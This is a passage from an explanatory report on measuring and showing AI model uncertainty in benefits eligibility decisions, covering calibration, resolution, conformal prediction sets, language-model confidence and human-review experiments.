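An ordinary model's score leaves out the second and third problems. It estimates how often people with this file are eligible, assuming that the file is accurate and the training data include enough similar people. Two applicants may both score 0.6, one because 60% of several thousand similar applicants were eligible and the other because the model is extrapolating from four. A caseworker should review the unusual case herself, while a doubtful income figure is best checked with a phone call. If the file is accurate and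 the training data include many people like the applicant, the office must either collect a new kind of information or accept some errors.

### Calibration and resolution

Suppose the benefits office has a second model that reads bank statements and sorts each payment into one of eight kinds, such as wages, a refund of expenses or a transfer between the applicant's own accounts. It gets half of them right, and it attaches a confidence to every label. Here are four ways it might do so:

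| Confidence | Share of labels that are right | Calibration error | Resolution (AUC) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every payment | 50% | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% for every payment | 50% | 40 points | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 90% for half, 10% for the other half | 90% and 10% | 0 points | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 95% for half, 85% for the other half | 90% and 10% | 40 points | 0.90 | 0.37 |

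A calibrated model is right as often as its confidence suggests. Resolution is how well the confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. The model in the first row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help a caseworker find its mistakes. The model in the last row is badly overconfident, yet a caseworker who checked only the payments marked 85% would find 45 of the 50 mistakes in every 100 payments.

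The same distinction applies to scores for eligibility. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, define a score as calibrated if, for every value r that the model gives,

P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r.

A model that gave every applicant the average rate of eligibility would satisfy this definition and tell the office nothing about any of them.

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort outputs into ten confidence bands of equal width. For each band, they calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of outputs that were right. They average these gaps, giving more weight to bands with more outputs. In the last row of the table, the gaps are 5 and 75 points and the two bands contain the same number of outputs, so the calibration error is 40 points.

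The AUC in the table measures resolution. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Developers often report a different AUC, which measures whether eligible people score higher than ineligible ones. That AUC doesn't directly show whether the model's confidence can identify its mistakes.

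The Brier score combines both qualities. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, define it as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. A model with a worse Brier score can become the better one once its probabilities are corrected. The last model in the table has a worse score than the first, but the office could replace its 95% predictions with 90% and its 85% predictions with 10%, which would turn it into the third. Correcting the second model's probabilities would only turn it into the first.

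This is why Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, treat resolution, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, as a harder problem than calibration. Developers can often correct poor calibration after training, but they usually have to change the model or its training to improve resolution.

Li and Steyvers also show mathematically that a less accurate model with better resolution can lead to better decisions. Suppose a caseworker sorts 70% of payments correctly on her own, whatever the model's confidence. If she follows the third model when its confidence is 90% and her own judgement otherwise, she'll be right 80% of the time. Another model gets 75% right but always gives a confidence of 75%. She does best by always following that model, but she'll then be right only 75% of the time. The calculation assumes that she uses the confidence perfectly, though greater resolution also improved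 people's decisions in Li and Steyvers' experiment.

### Calibrated for whom, and when

A model can be calibrated for applicants as a whole and badly wrong about some of them. Suppose it gives each of the 2,000 people it refuses a 15% probability of being eligible, and 300 of them are. The estimate is right overall. But if 25% of the 800 poor readers among them are eligible, it is ten points too low for poor readers and almost seven points too high for everyone else.

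The office can look for this by checking calibration within each group, but it needs many cases, including refusals that staff have rechecked. With too few cases, chance alone can make a good model look unfair. Dai, Tang and colleagues tested a standard measure of group calibration on their invented peer-review and credit cases, using about 50 groups. They applied it to the true probabilities, which are perfectly calibrated for every group, but it still showed an error at every sample size they tried because it is based on the largest gap.

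The effect can be large. Suppose the office rechecks 25 refusals in each of 30 groups, and the model's estimate that 25% of those refused are eligible is exactly right for every group. The largest gap between the estimate and a group's recheck result would still typically be around 20 percentage points. As with patterns in reports, the office should recheck the worst-looking group on new cases.

A model can also lose its calibration when conditions change. If employers cut shifts in a recession, perhaps 75% of the applicants the model scores at 0.6 will be eligible, rather than 60%. As Cruz and colleagues note, a score generally can't be calibrated to several populations at once. The office should repeat the check with recent cases, especially after it changes the rules for the benefit or the application form.

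### Building a prediction set

Instead of one label with a confidence, the payments model could return a prediction set, a list of labels built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. The usual method is called conformal prediction, and it works with any model that can score the possible labels. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version, which uses cases held back from training. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, it works like this:

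1. Staff find the correct label for 99 payments that the developers did not use to train the model.
2. For each payment, the office calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the payment was wages and the model gave wages 0.85, the error score is 0.15.
3. The office sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as its cut-off. Suppose this is 0.82.
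4. For a new payment, the set includes every label whose error score would be 0.82 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.18.

Suppose the model gives a new payment a probability of 0.55 for wages, 0.25 for a refund of expenses, 0.12 for a transfer and 0.08 for the other five kinds together. The set contains wages and a refund of expenses.

To choose the cut-off, the office adds one to the number of held-out cases, multiplies by the target and rounds up if necessary. Here that gives the 90th score (100 × 0.9 = 90). The new payment also has an error score, although nobody knows it yet. If the payment comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true label.

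The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. If the model gave all eight labels the same probability every time, each error score and the cut-off would be 0.875. Every set would then contain all eight, so the sets would be useless for narrowing down the correct label.

The guarantee holds on average over many payments and over the possible choices of the 99 held-out cases. With any particular set of 99, the true rate could easily be three points above or below 90%. With 999 cases, it would usually be within about one point.

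The 90% guarantee is an average over all payments, so a set containing only "wages" doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that this particular payment is wages. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 payments are regular salaries, and their sets contain the true label 97.5% of the time. The other 200 are irregular, and their sets contain it only 60% of the time. Overall, 780 + 120 = 900 sets are correct, which meets the guarantee, but applicants with irregular payments get much less protection than the 90% suggests. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe such sets as giving "personalized" uncertainty.

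Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, found this problem in photographs of 1,081 plant species. Sets meant to contain the right species 90% of the time were short, averaging 1.57 species. But for 421 species, the set contained the right answer less than half the time. Most photographs show common plants, so failures on rare ones hardly affect the overall success rate.

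When Ding and colleagues built the sets to reach 90% coverage for each species separately, the sets contained an average of 780 species because some species had too few examples. With only eight held-out photographs of a species, the rule requires the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the method has to include that species in every set. A compromise that made it easier for rare species to enter a set reduced the average to 2.57, but 180 species were still covered less than half the time.

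The benefits office could more easily make the guarantee hold for poor readers, because it has only two groups to consider and both are large. Staff could label 99 payments from each group and calculate a separate cut-off for each. They would need to repeat this if the kinds of payment applicants receive changed, because the guarantee depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones.

### Getting a confidence from a language model

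A language model could also sort the payments or read applicants' letters. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the answer has no single obvious probability.

One approach uses the probability the model gives to each token as it writes. If "refund of expenses" consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.49. Multiplying in this way gives long answers low figures because of their length, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.79. Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is. The office can also ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers are "wages" and three are "refund of expenses", the confidence in "wages" is 70%. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes semantic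 entropy, a refinement that groups answers by meaning, so that "salary" and "wages" count as agreement.

The methods are not interchangeable. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that tuning a model to be more helpful can worsen the calibration of its token probabilities, and *Position* (2026) cites evidence that calibration can deteriorate further after reinforcement learning.

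The confidence a model states is usually too high. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models tuned to follow instructions, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. This resembles the second row of the table above, and recalibration can't do much to fix it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* adds that changing the prompt doesn't consistently remove the overconfidence, though combining stated confidence with repeated answers can help.

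Comparisons between the methods can depend on the prompt used to measure token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions (20 combinations). They kept each answer and the model's stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probabilities. With only the question before the answer, token probabilities had an average AUC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 for stated confidence. With the prompt that had originally produced the answer, their average AUC was 0.757, higher than for stated confidence. The average token confidence in the same answers rose from 0.149 to 0.732.

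The better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations on both calibration and resolution. The main models were small, but the shift also appeared in four larger ones. An office that tests one prompt and then uses another may therefore learn very little from its test.

Stated confidence is also less reliable on unfamiliar material. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers asked a model each question several times, took the most common answer and averaged the confidence stated with it. The calibration error was 17.62 points on questions like those used in training and 30.53 on others. Extra training in stating confidence cut the errors to 9.67 and 18.19, so the error on unfamiliar questions was still nearly twice as large.

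A single confidence score also doesn't show why a language model is uncertain. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one missing a detail needed to answer it. They tested 16 ways of measuring confidence on five language models, including GPT-4.1. Their score for each method is 0 if rejecting the least confident answers is no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 if it removes mistakes as efficiently as possible.

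All 16 methods did worse when the questions had several right answers or when the researchers included the unanswerable ones. The score for stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262 with several right answers, and to 0.422 with the unanswerable questions. A method based on agreement can easily rate the model as uncertain when it has given two correct answers. In a benefits office, the unanswerable questions are the more serious problem. If an applicant writes "my hours changed" without saying when, the office should ask her, but the caseworker can't tell that from a confidence of 60%.

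Which method to trust is still unclear for newer models. Dai, Tang and colleagues gave 16 current models 25 labelled examples each and compared their probability estimates with the true probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest on the peer-review cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the credit cases. Extra examples didn't always help. As the number rose from none to 50, GPT-5.6 Luna's error more than doubled on peer review, from 0.199 to 0.411 (where 0 is perfect), but fell on credit risk. The cases are artificial and their descriptions follow fixed templates, so results on real files could differ.

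The office would do best to choose a model, a prompt and a method together, and measure their calibration and resolution on several hundred of its own cases. It should repeat the test whenever it changes any of the three. As *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* points out, even a well-calibrated model can make many avoidable errors if nobody acts differently when its confidence is low.

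### When the probability changes the decision

Let p be the probability that an applicant is ineligible. If the office refuses her, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and if it pays her, with probability p. Suppose that a wrongful refusal costs R and a wrongful payment costs W. Refusing her has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p)R < pW,

which is the same as

p > R / (R + W).

If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, the office should refuse an applicant only when the probability that she is ineligible is above 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. An applicant with a probability of 0.65 would get the label "ineligible", because she is more likely to be ineligible than eligible. But refusing her has an expected loss of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, and paying her has an expected loss of only 0.65, so the office should pay her.

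The label uses a threshold of 0.5, which minimises the number of errors. Cruz and colleagues' definitions imply that this threshold is right only if all errors count equally. For the office, the probability changes the decision only for applicants between 0.5 and 0.8. It makes no difference to someone at 0.3, whom the office should pay either way, or to someone at 0.9.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad an office treats one error as being relative to the other. An office that refuses anyone whose probability of being eligible is 0.4 or lower is using a threshold of 0.6 for ineligibility. It is therefore acting as if a wrongful refusal were only one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment, even if nobody there has considered that ratio. Showing the ratio to a panel of claimants and taxpayers would probably start a more useful argument than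 asking them whether 0.4 sounds fair.

The panel doesn't have to agree on an exact ratio. If its members think a wrongful refusal is somewhere between three and five times as bad, the threshold is between 0.75 and 0.83, and they disagree only about applicants in that range. Calibration errors matter most near the threshold. If the model gives 0.95 when the true figure is 0.88, the office should refuse either way, but if it gives 0.85 when the true figure is 0.75, the office will refuse people it ought to pay. The average calibration error doesn't show where the errors occur, so the office should check the scores around 0.8 separately.

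Prediction sets are much less useful for this decision. A set that contains both "eligible" and "ineligible" doesn't show whether the probability of being ineligible is 0.65 or 0.85, so a caseworker can't compare it with the 0.8 threshold. She could choose the action whose worst result is least bad, one of the strategies that Hullman and colleagues consider. Refusing an eligible person is a loss of 4 and paying an ineligible person is a loss of 1, so she would pay everyone with such a set, including people at 0.85, whom she would refuse if she could apply the threshold.

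The threshold assumes that the caseworker has no information beyond what the model used. Hullman and colleagues warn that when she has more, she may decide worse by trusting even a well-calibrated probability. Suppose the model gives a 0.85 probability that an applicant is ineligible, or odds of 85 to 15, but the caseworker has a letter from an employer that wasn't in the model's data. If, among people with the same file, such letters are ten times as common for eligible applicants as for ineligible ones, the odds fall to 8.5 to 15, a probability of about 0.36, and the caseworker should pay the applicant. But if the letter only repeats an income figure that the model already used, the probability is still 0.85.

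## Showing uncertainty to the person who decides

A probability helps an applicant only if the caseworker sees it, reads it correctly and can do something useful when the uncertainty is high. Developers can display the same estimate as a word, a number, a picture or shaded text, and the caseworker can misread any of them.

### One applicant in seven formats

Suppose a freelance designer applies to the benefits office. She qualifies if she earned £1,500 or less last month, but two of her invoices are missing. The model estimates her income at £1,580, with a 65% probability that it was over the limit. The office refuses people only when that probability is above 80%, so the caseworker should pay her.

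| Format | What the caseworker sees | How she might misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Probably ineligible" | "Probably" could mean 55% or 90%, and the 80% threshold lies between them |
| Percentage | "Ineligible: 65%" | She may take 65% for the model's general accuracy, or refuse anyone above 50% |
| Frequency | "Of 100 applicants with files like this, 65 are ineligible" | She may picture 100 freelance designers, when the model compared something else |
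| Interval | "Income £1,250 to £1,900 (90% interval)" | She may treat the ends as hard limits, or every income between them as equally likely |
| Dot plot | 20 dots along an income scale, 13 of them above £1,500 | She may think that each dot is a real applicant |
| Prediction set | "Eligible or ineligible" | She may conclude that the chances are even |
| Highlighted text | "She earned £1,580 from freelance work", with the figure shaded red | She may assume that somebody has checked the unshaded words |

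A caseworker who reads "high confidence" can't tell whether the developer meant 75% or 95%, even though words look like the easiest format for showing uncertainty. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues chose words for an experiment partly because researchers disagree about which percentages count as high confidence. One study treated 75% as high and another as medium. That disagreement seems at least as good a reason to avoid words.

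The interval and the dot plot contain much the same information about the designer's income, but the caseworker has to guess from the interval how much of the probability lies above £1,500, whereas she can count the dots on the dot plot. The best evidence for dot plots comes from *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), in which people decided when to leave for a bus whose arrival time was uncertain. People who saw a plot of 50 dots earned 97% of the best achievable payoff on average, about five percentage points more than the control group.

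Highlighting usefully shows the caseworker what to check, which here is the income figure. However, a language model may also give a word a low probability merely because another word would have done just as well, such as "self-employed" for "freelance", and the shading looks the same in both cases.

### More trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing a model's confidence can change how people use the model without improving their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, they asked people to guess, with the help of a model's prediction, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, education and occupation. Participants who saw the model's confidence tended to follow its prediction when confidence was above 80% and doubt it when confidence was below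 60%, as a designer would hope, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, attribute this to overlapping abilities, since participants also struggled with the cases in which the model had low confidence.

In two online experiments by Marusich and colleagues, people who saw a calibrated uncertainty estimate for each case made better decisions than people who saw only the model's predictions. In the second experiment, the benefit held across several ways of displaying the estimate. A developer should therefore probably focus on the quality of the estimate before choosing whether to show it as a percentage or as dots.

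People also judge a model by its record, if they can see it. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated confidence affected whether people believed a prediction, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. Caseworkers in a benefits office rarely find out that a refusal was wrong, so they have little experience that would help them question an overconfident display.

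Adding explanations doesn't seem to solve the problem. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice but didn't improve their performance compared with showing them only the AI's confidence.

### Confidence that points the wrong way

In the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, 184 people each solved 20 logic puzzles. For each one, they chose one of five answers, saw an AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got only about 26% right.

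The script attached high confidence to a right answer or low confidence to a wrong one on eight puzzles, which the researchers called well calibrated. It did the reverse on seven, and its confidence was medium on the other five. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the well-calibrated puzzles but by only 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

This is weaker evidence for calibration than it looks. On the well-calibrated puzzles, the script's confidence also had perfect resolution, so the experiment can't separate the effects of calibration and resolution. It also didn't compare a good system with a bad one, because every participant saw both kinds of puzzle from the same AI. Over the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the label was right eight times and wrong seven times, which is little better than chance. The puzzles also differed, and some may have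 been harder than others. The experiment does show that people follow the label, and that this helps them when the label is right.

Low confidence in right answers did more damage than high confidence in wrong ones. When the AI showed low confidence in a right answer, participants who had started with a wrong answer usually stuck to it. Participants who had started with the right answer kept it more often than they gave it up, even when the AI was wrong and showed high confidence. In a benefits office, a model that shows low confidence in a correct answer could lead a caseworker to keep her own mistake.

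In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) changed calibration by a more realistic amount. In one experiment, 150 people read rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and could revise their decisions after seeing the model's prediction of repayment. Each person saw 20 predictions from one version of the model. Recalibration had cut the average calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. People who saw the recalibrated model didn't trust it significantly more than those who saw the original, and their decisions followed its predictions about as closely. That isn't very surprising, since few people would notice a shift of six or eight points across 20 cases.

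### Adjusting the number to suit the reader

Nizri and colleagues also tried changing the displayed probabilities to allow for how people perceive them. Prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. If p is the stated probability, the perceived probability is

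w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ sets the strength of the distortion. With γ at 0.71, a figure that an international survey had produced for Americans, 90% feels like about 79% and 10% feels like about 17%. To make someone feel a probability of 79%, the display should therefore state 90%.

With this adjustment, people's decisions about both rain and loans followed the model significantly more closely than with calibration alone. But the researchers didn't measure whether people decided better. The adjustment would do harm in an office with a fixed threshold. Suppose an applicant has a 75% probability of being ineligible. The screen would show about 87%, and a caseworker who compared that with the 80% threshold would refuse someone she should pay.

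In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found across several tasks that people made more accurate final decisions when an AI seemed more confident than it was. Exaggeration can help because people often underuse good advice. Suppose a caseworker and a model disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases, and the model is right in 80 of them. If she follows it half the time, regardless of who is right, she'll be right in 50 cases on average. If exaggerated confidence leads her to follow it 90% of the time, she'll be right in 74.

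Fregosi and colleagues object that the same exaggeration also makes people accept wrong advice, which matters more when the stakes are high. The benefit disappears if the model is right less often than its user when they disagree. If the model were right in only 30 of the 100 cases, following it 90% of the time would reduce the caseworker's score from 50 to 34. An office would have to know in advance whether the model or the caseworker was more often right in these cases, both for applicants in general and for poor readers and shift workers. It would also keep a false probability in the file of a person who may want to appeal. A better remedy for caseworkers who ignore good advice is to show them how often the model was right when they overruled it.

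### Trials of prediction sets

A prediction set can inform its reader through the labels it contains and through its length. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of length in a randomised trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. Some people received conformal sets, which grow longer when the model is less certain, while others received fixed-length sets that contained the true answer at the same overall rate. The people with conformal sets were more accurate.

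The advantage over simpler displays is less clear. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with the model's single best label and with a fixed number of top labels. On easy images, the sets did no better than the other displays and sometimes did worse. They had some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were short.

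In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked whether people should be free to choose an answer outside the prediction set. Their 2,751 participants labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set than when they could go outside it.

A benefits office should be slow to copy that restriction. If the true answer isn't in the set, a caseworker who must choose from the set will be wrong. In the earlier example of sorting bank payments, the sets contained the true label 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time for irregular payments. The restriction would therefore cap the caseworker's accuracy on irregular payments at 60%, even if she had evidence that the people labelling images lacked, such as a letter from the employer that settled the matter.

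Hullman and colleagues explain why people may use a set badly when they are free to choose. A set contains no ranking, so the reader has to supply one. Readers could do several things with the earlier set of "wages or a refund of expenses", in which wages had a probability of 55% and a refund 25%:

- A caseworker might treat the two labels as equally likely and pick one, throwing away the model's preference for wages.
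- She might rely on her experience. If she believes that 70% of all payments are wages and 5% are refunds, she may divide the 90% guarantee between them in that proportion and conclude that the payment is wages with a probability of 84%.
- She might extend the set to labels that resemble its members, and consider a holiday payment because it is a bit like wages.

The second habit seems the most dangerous because it feels like careful reasoning. Some people in the image-labelling study by Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues described something similar, where they chose a label themselves and then checked whether the set contained it. A long set will contain almost any reasonable guess, so finding one's guess in it is weak confirmation, and weakest when the model is least certain.

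Others in that study used the set to narrow the possibilities before looking closely at the image. This is easier to defend when there are a thousand possible labels, because nobody can consider them all.

### Health professionals

Hullman and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues interviewed clinicians in 2022 and found two uses for prediction sets. A doctor could check that a dangerous condition was absent from the set before giving a drug that would be risky for someone who had it. She could also keep a patient in hospital if the set included a critical condition. In both cases, she needs to know whether she can safely rule out a particular condition, rather than which condition is most likely. The interviews show how clinicians expect to use prediction sets, but not whether patients would do better as a result.

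In *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) tested displays on 302 people, most of them doctors. Participants sorted images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. When they saw a model's probability for each of the seven, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. The probabilities worked better than a display of similar past images, and the least experienced participants gained the most.

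The comparison was with no AI, so the increase reflects both the model's advice and the display of its uncertainty. A third group who saw only the most likely diagnosis would have separated the two effects. The researchers also tested a faulty AI and found that it misled experts as well as beginners.

### Uncertainty in a language model's answer

A language model's answer can contain a dozen claims, some much less reliable than others. Showing which claims are uncertain ought to be more useful than giving one figure for the whole answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 graduates who did not work in medicine. Each answered eight hard medical questions using answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. They could also follow links or search the web.

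The group that saw no uncertainty information answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. The group that saw a bar with one score for the whole answer got 61.7% right, the group that saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step got 64.6%, and the group that saw each word shaded by how uncertain the model was about it got 64.8%. These differences could easily be due to chance.

People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who were shown no uncertainty. Agreement rose by about six points when the AI was right and by about the same when it was wrong, so the benefit and the harm cancelled out.

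The diagram had a more worrying effect. People who saw it clicked on links in 31.8% of trials, compared with 55.7% without an uncertainty display, and searched the web in 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Yet they were less confident in their own answers (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. In a benefits office, this would be a problem because a caseworker who has studied a breakdown of the model's uncertainty may feel that she has checked the case, even though only a phone call would have revealed the missing invoices.

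The scores differed in both their level of detail and the method used to produce them, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the effects. They were also probably overconfident, as language models usually are. The results don't prove that detailed displays can't work, but anyone who introduces one should count how often staff still check other sources.

Small changes in wording can matter too. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, an earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), found that the first-person phrase in its title reduced people's reliance on a model's wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" worked less well.

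### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Whether a hedge helps depends mostly on which answers it is attached to. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which of 24 similar pieces to place in a pattern. The person can't see the AI's board, so an instruction such as "the pink piece" may easily lead to the wrong piece. They showed 210 people recorded games in which GPT-4.1 had placed the pieces, and asked them whether they would accept each move. GPT-4.1 had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

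Five groups judged the same moves with different information. The last column below is calculated from the published figures and treats a judgement as correct if the person accepted a right move or did not accept a wrong one.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | about 43% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% | about 56% |
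| The same, with hedges that the researchers placed on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | about 67% |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | about 54% |
| The original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% | about 68% |

With only the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. An exact description helped a good deal, even though it expressed no uncertainty, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Similarly, the income figure the model used may help a caseworker more than a label of "medium confidence".

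Hedges helped further when the researchers used the right answers to place them on about half of the wrong moves, which no real system could do. When they instead added a hedge wherever the AI's stated probabilities were widely spread, people did slightly worse than with the description alone, although that difference could be due to chance. People would have been right more often, 64% of the time, if they had rejected every move, but they would never have finished a puzzle.

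The AI's own uncertainty was a poor guide to which moves were wrong. Of the 42 moves that received such a hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong. Since about 64% of all the moves were wrong, hedges placed at random would have marked wrong moves almost as often. When a correct move was hedged, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. People were also slightly more likely to accept wrong moves that had no hedge (62% rather than 56%), as if the lack of a hedge meant the move was right.

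A separate test shows one reason the hedges were poorly placed. When Poelitz and colleagues put similar-looking pieces on the board, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the stated uncertainty hardly changed. The models tended to move their confidence from the right piece to a lookalike instead of dividing it between them. If a benefits model confused two applicants with the same name in this way, its confidence would not warn the caseworker.

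These people judged recorded games, so their choices didn't affect what the AI did next. In live use, they might have learned to discount its expressions of uncertainty. But caseworkers who learn to ignore false alarms will also miss real ones.

### Effects on people's own confidence

A caseworker who weighs a model's confidence against her own needs to judge independently how sure she is. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that this judgment drifts. In the study, 270 people predicted incomes in three rounds of 40 cases, working alone in the first and last rounds. In the middle round, they also saw the predictions of an AI that was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence of 80.4%.

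During the middle round, people's confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer in the last round, when they no longer had the AI. Their accuracy averaged about 64% and didn't change significantly between rounds. Someone with average accuracy whose confidence moved all the way to 80.4% would therefore have overstated her accuracy by about 16 points.

Every participant worked with the AI, so Li and colleagues can't show how much confidence would have shifted through practice alone. The shift was weaker when participants learned after each case whether they had been right, and the difference between the first and last rounds was then no longer significant.

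Suppose a benefits office gives no such feedback and tells caseworkers to overrule the model only when their confidence is higher than the model's. A model with high confidence may then gradually make caseworkers more confident, including in the kinds of cases they judge poorly. Asking them what evidence they have would be safer than asking how confident they feel.

### Why the experiments disagree

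Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Experiments that displayed the AI's confidence did not get significantly better results than those that didn't.

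That last finding compares experiments that also differed in their tasks and models, so it can't rule out a benefit from a good display. It does make it likely that any benefit from displaying confidence depends on how reliable the confidence is or who is reading it.

The benefits office's figures show how much both of these matter. Suppose again that the screen marks 500 of the 2,000 refusals as doubtful, and that a caseworker decides those 500 herself and leaves the rest alone. If the model's confidence has good resolution, the 500 contain 200 of its 300 mistakes. If it has none, they contain only 75. The caseworker may know no more than the model and decide 60% of the marked cases correctly, or she may phone applicants and get 85% right. The total number of wrong decisions among the 2,000 would then be:

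| | She gets 60% of marked cases right | She gets 85% of marked cases right |
|---|---|---|
| No resolution | 425 | 300 |
| Good resolution | 300 | 175 |

Without the caseworker, the number is 300. The office improves on that only when the marks point to real mistakes and she can find out something that the model didn't know. Good resolution alone leaves the number at 300, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in their income task, where people and the model struggled with the same cases. Extra knowledge alone also leaves it at 300, because she uses it on the wrong files. With neither, the display makes matters worse.

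The task affects both conditions. In laboratory experiments, people usually see the same facts as the model, or fewer, so they can seldom correct it, whereas a caseworker can ask for an invoice the model hasn't seen. But a researcher can reveal the answer to a puzzle or an image a moment later, so participants can learn how far to trust a prediction marked "65%", which caseworkers seldom get the chance to do. The number of possible answers matters too. A short list of possible diagnoses can keep a doctor from overlooking a rare disease, but a list doesn't help in this way when a caseworker can only pay or refuse.

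For the freelance designer, the caseworker's screen might read: "Two invoices are missing. We estimate her income at £1,580, and the limit is £1,500. There is a 65% chance that she is over it. Refuse only above 80%. Ask for the invoices first." This puts the probability next to the threshold, so the caseworker doesn't have to judge whether 65% is high enough, and it shows what would settle the question. The office should still test this screen against one without the probability. None of the experiments above involved caseworkers deciding real claims, and any benefit might come entirely from the line about the invoices.

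## Using uncertainty to send cases to human review

A caseworker who sees "65%" on her screen still has to decide what to do about it. The office could instead set a rule that assigns cases based on the model's uncertainty, so that nobody has to interpret a probability.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much such a rule might improve accuracy. Twenty people each solved ten visual puzzles while seeing an AI's answer and its probabilities, and got 60.5% right. The researchers then calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% under a rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise kept the person's answer. The whole gain came from puzzles where the AI was right and people had rejected its answer. The rule would have corrected slightly fewer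 of the AI's mistakes than people did (31.2% rather than 37.5%). The researchers calculated these results afterwards from 20 people's answers, so the rule might do worse with new people.

### Leaving doubtful cases to a caseworker

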